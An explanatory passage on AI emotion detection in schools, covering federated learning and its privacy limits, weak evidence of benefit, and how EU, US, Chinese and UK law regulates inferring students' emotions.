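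Federated learning trains one shared model without collecting everybody's data in one place. Each laptop or phone receives a copy of the model and adjusts it using that student's data. It then sends only the adjustments to a server, which averages them:

change to shared model = (change₁ + change₂ + … + change_N) / N

If training on three laptops changes one of the model's weights by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, the server changes that weight in the shared model by their average, 0.2. It then sends the new version back to the laptops, and the process repeats. The students' pictures and recordings are supposed to stay on the laptops.

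The researchers report that this reduces accuracy only slightly. Their model had a precision of 87%, compared with 90% for a system that sends faces to a central server. Two experts in educational psychology reviewed 120 of the model's classifications and agreed with about 70% of those for anxiety and 85% of those for happiness. The researchers did not check the classifications against the students' own reports.

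The learning results are weak evidence that the software helped. Average grades rose from 71.2% in the semester before the software was introduced to 79.7% in the semester with it, and a participation score rose from 67.5% to 77.6%. Gutiérrez and colleagues report no control group, ran no significance tests and acknowledge that they can't establish a cause. Easier exams or different courses could have produced the same change. Even if the supportive messages helped, that would not be evidence for federated learning, which changes where the data is processed but not what students read.

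The evidence on privacy is also confusing. In a questionnaire completed by 42 students and six instructors, confidence in privacy averaged 4.4 out of 5, yet the researchers list as a limitation that they did not evaluate users' perceptions of privacy. A separate usability survey of 58 students and seven teachers gave a favourable score of 81.2 out of 100, but it included only people who had actively used the system, so it would have missed anyone who disliked the system enough to avoid it.

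Some of the data seems to have left the students' devices after all. The dashboard is supposed to show teachers only anonymous summaries, but the sample screen shows a single student's forum post with the label "anxiety" and a confidence score. A teacher who knows the class could probably guess who wrote it. The researchers also plot individual students' grades against their main detected emotions, and they hold a dataset of "sensitive emotional information" that other researchers can apply to use. Both would probably require individual records outside the students' laptops.

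Even a strict version of federated learning can leak information. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) showed that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from the adjustments a device sends. Gutiérrez and colleagues encrypt the adjustments on their way to the server, which protects them from eavesdroppers but not from whoever runs the server. Secure aggregation helps hide them from the server's operator too. If one phone's adjustment is 3 and another's is 5, the phones can agree on a random number, such as 7, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 10 and −2, which add up to the correct total of 8 without revealing either adjustment.

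Deleting a student's data completely is also difficult. Students in Ecuador could withdraw their consent, and the researchers promised to erase all of their data. But the shared model had already been trained on it. Removing one student's influence generally means retraining the model without her data or using a method that approximates this, and the researchers describe neither.

Summaries for teachers need a minimum group size. A report that 20% of students seem stressed identifies nobody in a lecture of 200, but in a tutorial of five it refers to one student, and the other four may know who. Comparing reports can also reveal individuals. If a dashboard shows six stressed students on Monday and five on Tuesday, when only Ana is absent, the teacher may conclude that Ana was stressed on Monday.

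These techniques mainly limit who can obtain the data. They don't correct false estimates, and a student who knows that her laptop is checking her face for boredom may still feign interest, even if the video never leaves the machine. They also don't make it easier to refuse monitoring. A school could adopt an excellent federated system and still make it compulsory, even if the camera also records her brother in the background.

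Showing the results only to the student would go further, because a teacher couldn't grade or punish her for an estimate the teacher never saw. She could ignore the software when it was wrong and switch it off without explaining why. It might still make her worry about a feeling she didn't have, and a parent could still demand to see the screen. The school would also lose a benefit it wanted, because the software wouldn't alert any adult that she needed help unless she chose to share the results.

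## What does the law allow?

In the European Union, a school may not use AI to infer students' emotions from their faces, voices or bodies, but it can usually infer them from clicks and typed words. No federal law in the United States bans either practice. China and the United Kingdom have special rules for software that recognises students' faces, but those rules are about identifying students, not estimating how they feel.

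### The European ban

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of uses of AI outright. One of them, in Article 5(1)(f), is inferring people's emotions at work or in education. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
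2. The system infers a person's emotions.
3. It does so in a workplace or an educational institution.
4. Its purpose is neither medical nor safety-related.

The ban covers both companies that sell boredom detectors to schools and schools that use them. It applies to students of any age, in person or online, even if they consent.

The Commission's guidelines apply the ban in Article 5(1)(f) only to systems that use biometric data, a requirement the article itself doesn't mention. The Commission takes this requirement from the Act's definition of emotion recognition. Biometric data here means personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, including facial expressions, voice, heartbeat, brain waves, eye movements and typing rhythm. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's top court can settle what the Act means. If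 the court read the article literally, the ban would also cover systems that infer emotions from text.

The Act gives two main reasons for the ban. The first is that the science is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, as the dispute over facial expressions also suggests. The second is that unequal power makes it hard for students and employees to object. The ban could still make sense if detectors improved, because that would weaken only the first reason.

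*Chapter XII* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could owe €70 million. For small companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000.

### Which uses the ban covers

The table applies the Commission's examples to schools and universities.

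| Use | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring students' interest or attention from their faces | Yes | The Commission treats this as inferring emotion |
| Tracking eye movements to catch cheating in an online exam | No, unless the software also infers emotions such as anxiety | Gaze alone is not an emotion |
| Inferring emotions from typing rhythm | Yes | Typing rhythm is biometric data |
| Inferring emotions from the content of written text | No | The content is not biometric data |
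| A language app with emotion recognition, used privately | No | No educational institution is involved |
| The same app, required by a school | Yes | The school has brought it into education |
| Detecting burnout or depression | Yes | The medical exception does not cover it |
| Helping an autistic student understand other people's emotions | No | The medical exception covers it |
| Training actors or teachers through role play | No, if the results can't affect their assessment | The Commission allows this use for learning |

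*Prohibited practices*, a summary from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also gives monitoring students' attention as an example of a banned use. The headbands from Jinhua would almost certainly be illegal in a European school, as would a wristband that a school used to monitor stress. If a court counted uncertainty as an emotion, a spoken tutor such as ITSPOKE, which monitored students' speech for uncertainty, could still analyse a student's words but not her tone of voice.

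The Commission limits the medical exception to therapeutic uses of certified medical devices and excludes general monitoring of wellbeing. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but only where there is an explicit need and no less intrusive method would work. A school might be able to justify briefly monitoring a student near dangerous machinery, but it would struggle to justify analysing every student's voice all year in case one of them was suicidal.

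The heads-up rate that some Chinese universities record would be a hard case. Software could lawfully count raised heads, because detecting a visible movement is not emotion recognition by itself. But the ban would probably apply if the university used the count to infer that students were paying attention. Reporting only a class average might not avoid the ban. The 2025 guidelines exempt systems that measure the general noise and mood of a crowd without inferring any individual's emotions, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count a concert system as emotion recognition when it screens individual faces and voices to judge the audience's mood.

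### What falls through the gaps

A tutor that estimates confusion from wrong answers and hint requests is probably outside the ban, because a wrong answer is not a characteristic of the student's body. Some log-based detectors also use mouse movements, which is riskier because the Commission counts distinctive patterns of movement during a task as biometric data. The time between answers is even harder to classify. A cautious developer could use the answers and leave out data on how the student moved or typed.

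Fatigue is outside the ban because the Act treats it as a physical state, like pain. The draft guidelines apply this to software that detects drowsiness from a driver's face, posture and eyes. Software using a classroom camera could label a student with drooping eyelids either "tired", which seems lawful, or "bored", which doesn't. The Commission warns companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, and a regulator would probably also object to calling boredom fatigue.

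Neither set of guidelines settles whether the ban covers cognitive load, which isn't a feeling but isn't clearly a physical state like pain either. The Commission treats inferring attention as banned even though attention isn't among the Act's examples of emotions, so a school that estimated overload from students' pupil size or brain waves would be taking a legal risk. Estimating it from their answers would be much less risky.

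The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out several other ambiguities:

- The Act distinguishes emotions from fatigue and pain, but all of these can produce similar expressions. It's also unclear whether a mood counts as an emotion.
- The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. A system that predicted from a student's face that she meant to drop out might therefore escape the ban, although the Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions too.
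- A product may infer emotions only as a secondary function, as a tool for transcribing meetings might. The Commission's example of exam software suggests that the ban still applies, but the Act doesn't spell this out.
- EU data protection law defines biometric data more narrowly, as data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's preamble says that its own definition should be interpreted in the light of that one. If a court took this to mean that the data must be able to identify someone, many emotion detectors would escape the ban.

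The last problem could matter most, because software doesn't need to know who a student is to estimate whether she is bored.

### Is the ban too narrow or too broad?

The argument for widening the ban is that the reasons for it also apply to software that analyzes what students write. Students can't easily refuse a required tutoring program that reads their messages, just as they can't refuse a camera, and estimates based on their words may be no more accurate than those based on their faces. The EU's data protection bodies wanted to ban inferring emotions almost everywhere, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research.

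Treating text differently is also defensible, because students choose what they type, unlike their heart rate. A tutor also has to process their answers to teach them, whereas a camera collects extra data. This argument is stronger for a tutor that responds to a message than for software that searches all of a student's private writing.

The argument that the ban is too broad is strongest for tools that students want. For example, a university might offer a wristband that shows stress estimates only to the student wearing it. Nobody could use the estimates to mark or punish her, but the Commission gives no general exception for such tools in education. It is arguably stricter with students than with employees, because it allows some emotion recognition for employees' personal training if managers never see the results.

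The ban may also make it harder to find out whether detectors help. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but the exemption for developing products doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A company that ran a randomised trial of its frustration detector in European schools could therefore break the law. For now, students probably lose little from the ban, since the experiments comparing detectors with timers or random prompts found no clear benefit from the detector.

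### Which other systems are high-risk?

A system that the ban doesn't cover may still count as "high-risk", which makes it legal but subject to extra duties. Its provider has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. In education, the category covers four uses: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, deciding what level of education a student can have, and detecting cheating in tests. Emotion recognition based on biometric data is a separate high-risk category wherever it is legal. The Commission argues that this category includes a smartwatch that estimates its owner's mood, even if only the owner sees the result.

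Most log-based detectors would be in neither category. The draft guidelines exclude tutors that adapt to a student's performance and dashboards that track engagement, because they support learning without deciding a student's future. The exclusion no longer applies if a teacher uses the output, such as a weekly engagement score, for final marks.

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of examples for schools and companies, also excludes cameras that watch corridors for bullying, unless they identify people remotely. Software that scans students' writing for signs of suicide isn't among the four educational uses either. The Act therefore seems to impose stricter duties on software that detects cheating than on software that looks for distress in students' writing, even though a false distress alert could lead to police visiting a student's home.

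These classifications are not final. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted on the draft from May to 23 June 2026.

An EU amendment in summer 2026 also postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here, including education (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market by the new date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. A private school could therefore keep using an unmodified older product indefinitely, but a state school probably could not.

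The amendment left the ban on inferring emotions unchanged, but the European Union added a rule that could help with the lack of evidence on fairness. Developers and users of AI may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data won't do. This could make it harder for a company to cite privacy law as a reason for not checking whether its detector works for disabled students.

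### What the GDPR adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to clicks and text as well as faces. A school needs a legal basis for collecting the data, must collect no more than it needs, and generally can't reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. If the monitoring is likely to put students' rights at high risk, the school must assess the risks before it starts. Students can ask for their data and have inaccurate data corrected, and they have some protection against important decisions made entirely by software.

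The law gives health data extra protection. An estimate that a student is depressed probably counts as health data, even if it's wrong, while one that she is briefly bored probably doesn't. Stress falls somewhere between the two, and a term's worth of stress scores reveals more about her health than a single reading.

Consent is a weak legal basis in schools. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after a school used face recognition to record 22 students' attendance. Their families had agreed, but the authority ruled the consent invalid because students depend on their school. It also found that the school could have taken attendance in a less intrusive way. The same reasoning would apply to a school that used cameras to estimate boredom when it could ask students if they were bored.

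Regulators also acted against emotion detection before the AI Act existed. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that in 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by analysing emotions in recorded calls with customers. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and stressed that employees were in a vulnerable position. It treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, so its decision didn't depend on the disputed definition of biometric data.

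Spain's data protection authority has told schools that teachers may not check pupils' mobile phones, and the ban extends to pupils' conversations with AI (Chiappe, 2026, *Spanish data protection agency bans teachers from checking pupils' mobile phones*). A school that wants warnings from a wellbeing chatbot will need a way to get them without teachers reading through the chats.

### Has anyone enforced these rules?

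National authorities gained the power to enforce the AI Act's bans on 2 August 2025. The opening article in the Future of Privacy Forum's series, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, found early in 2026 that none had announced any action. By September, the Danish regulator had completed its first inspections, including some in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). No authority seems to have publicly penalised a school or an education company for inferring students' emotions.

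One reason may be that enforcement is split between authorities. Ireland's proposed law would make the Workplace Relations Commission responsible for emotion recognition at work, but it doesn't specify which parts of the bans the data protection authority would enforce. A student might not know where to send a complaint.

Fines may also do little to deter state schools. Both the GDPR and the AI Act let each country decide how far to fine public bodies, and Belgium exempts them from GDPR fines. *Zuid-Kempen school group faces 1,000 euro GDPR fine after EU adviser's view* (Rijo, 2026) describes a dispute over whether privately run schools with public subsidies are also exempt. An adviser to the EU's top court thinks they aren't, but the court doesn't have to agree. The large fines are more likely to worry the companies that sell the software.

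### The United States

American law mostly regulates who can see student data and leaves schools free to decide what to infer from it. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), from 1974, covers schools that receive federal education money. These schools generally need consent to disclose a student's records, but they can share them without consent with a software company that performs a service for the school under the school's direct control. FERPA doesn't prohibit a school from recording that a student seemed anxious.

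If the school or its supplier keeps that record, parents can usually inspect it and ask the school to correct it. These rights pass to students when they turn 18 or start college. If the school still refuses to correct the record after a hearing, the family can add a statement of disagreement but can't sue under FERPA. The heaviest penalty is the loss of federal funding, which the government has never imposed.

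The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, a less familiar federal law, could matter more. It requires schools to get parental consent before making a student take part in a federally funded "survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals psychological problems. An algorithm that flags depression could arguably count as an analysis, although Congress had questionnaires in mind and courts haven't settled the question.

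The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies that collect data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. They now need separate parental consent for many disclosures to third parties and can't keep children's data indefinitely. The amended rule counts face templates and voiceprints as personal information if software can use them to recognise someone. The FTC dropped proposed wording that covered all data derived from a child's face or voice, which would have included many emotion estimates more directly.

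Under COPPA, schools can often consent on parents' behalf when a company uses student data only for education. The FTC considered adding detailed conditions for this to the COPPA rule but left them out, so companies still rely on the agency's guidance. COPPA covers only children under 13, so it doesn't protect older students who use the same software.

State laws fill some gaps. Tennessee comes closest to regulating affect detection directly, by requiring written consent before schools collect data on students' facial expressions, brain waves, skin conductance, heart-rate variability, posture or eye movements. Florida forbids schools to collect students' biometric information. California bars education companies from selling schoolchildren's data or using them for targeted advertising, and many other states have similar laws. These limits on sales and advertising would not stop tutoring software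 from estimating a student's frustration in order to teach.

Illinois has the most feared biometric law, because people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. Companies need written permission before they scan the geometry of someone's face. But the law exempts public schools, and courts have dismissed cases against private universities because those that handle student loans fall under an exemption for financial institutions. Software suppliers have no such general exemption. In a case against Meta, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that the law covers a face scan only if it can identify someone, which could protect a supplier whose software measures only expressions.

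### China

China's rules on face recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. Before using face recognition, an organisation must have a specific purpose and a real need for it, and must assess its effects. If the organisation relies on consent, that consent must be voluntary and separate from any other agreement, and a parent must consent for a child under 14. The organisation can't make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would work.

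These rules would restrict a university that used faces to record attendance. They wouldn't clearly apply to software that counted raised heads without identifying anyone, because the rules define face recognition as a way of recognising individuals. Nanjing University's statement that it doesn't recognise faces "without authorisation" is therefore legally important, but it doesn't settle whether the university should measure attention at all.

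China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. A primary school that stored a named child's attention scores would therefore need a strong reason and parental consent, even if it used no camera. University students don't get this blanket protection, although biometric and health data are sensitive at any age. In 2019 an education ministry official warned schools to collect as little student data as possible, but did not ban emotion detection.

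Chinese regulators have also encouraged some emotion detection. In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed that providers of chatbots with human-like personalities should assess users' emotions and dependence, and step in when a user seemed to be in danger. European law largely prohibits schools from using a chatbot to assess emotions from a student's voice, but it does not prohibit assessments based only on the student's words.

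### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's ban, although its version of the GDPR imposes similar duties. In England and Wales, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 requires a school to get written consent from at least one parent before using biometric recognition on a child, and to stop if the other parent objects in writing. A child under 18 can refuse even if both parents agree, and the school must then offer a reasonable alternative.

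That gives a seven-year-old a veto, which few other laws do. But the Act covers only systems meant to identify people, such as fingerprint readers in a canteen. It would not cover a camera that estimated a child's mood without identifying her, so she would have to rely on general data protection law.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, has enforced that general law against schools. In 2024 it reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex for using face recognition to take canteen payments without first assessing the risks. The school had assumed consent unless parents opted out, which the regulator did not accept. In 2022 the regulator had also warned organisations against relying on emotion analysis, because the technology was immature and could discriminate. A British school that bought an attention camera could therefore face regulatory action, but it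 could defend the purchase more easily than a school in the EU.
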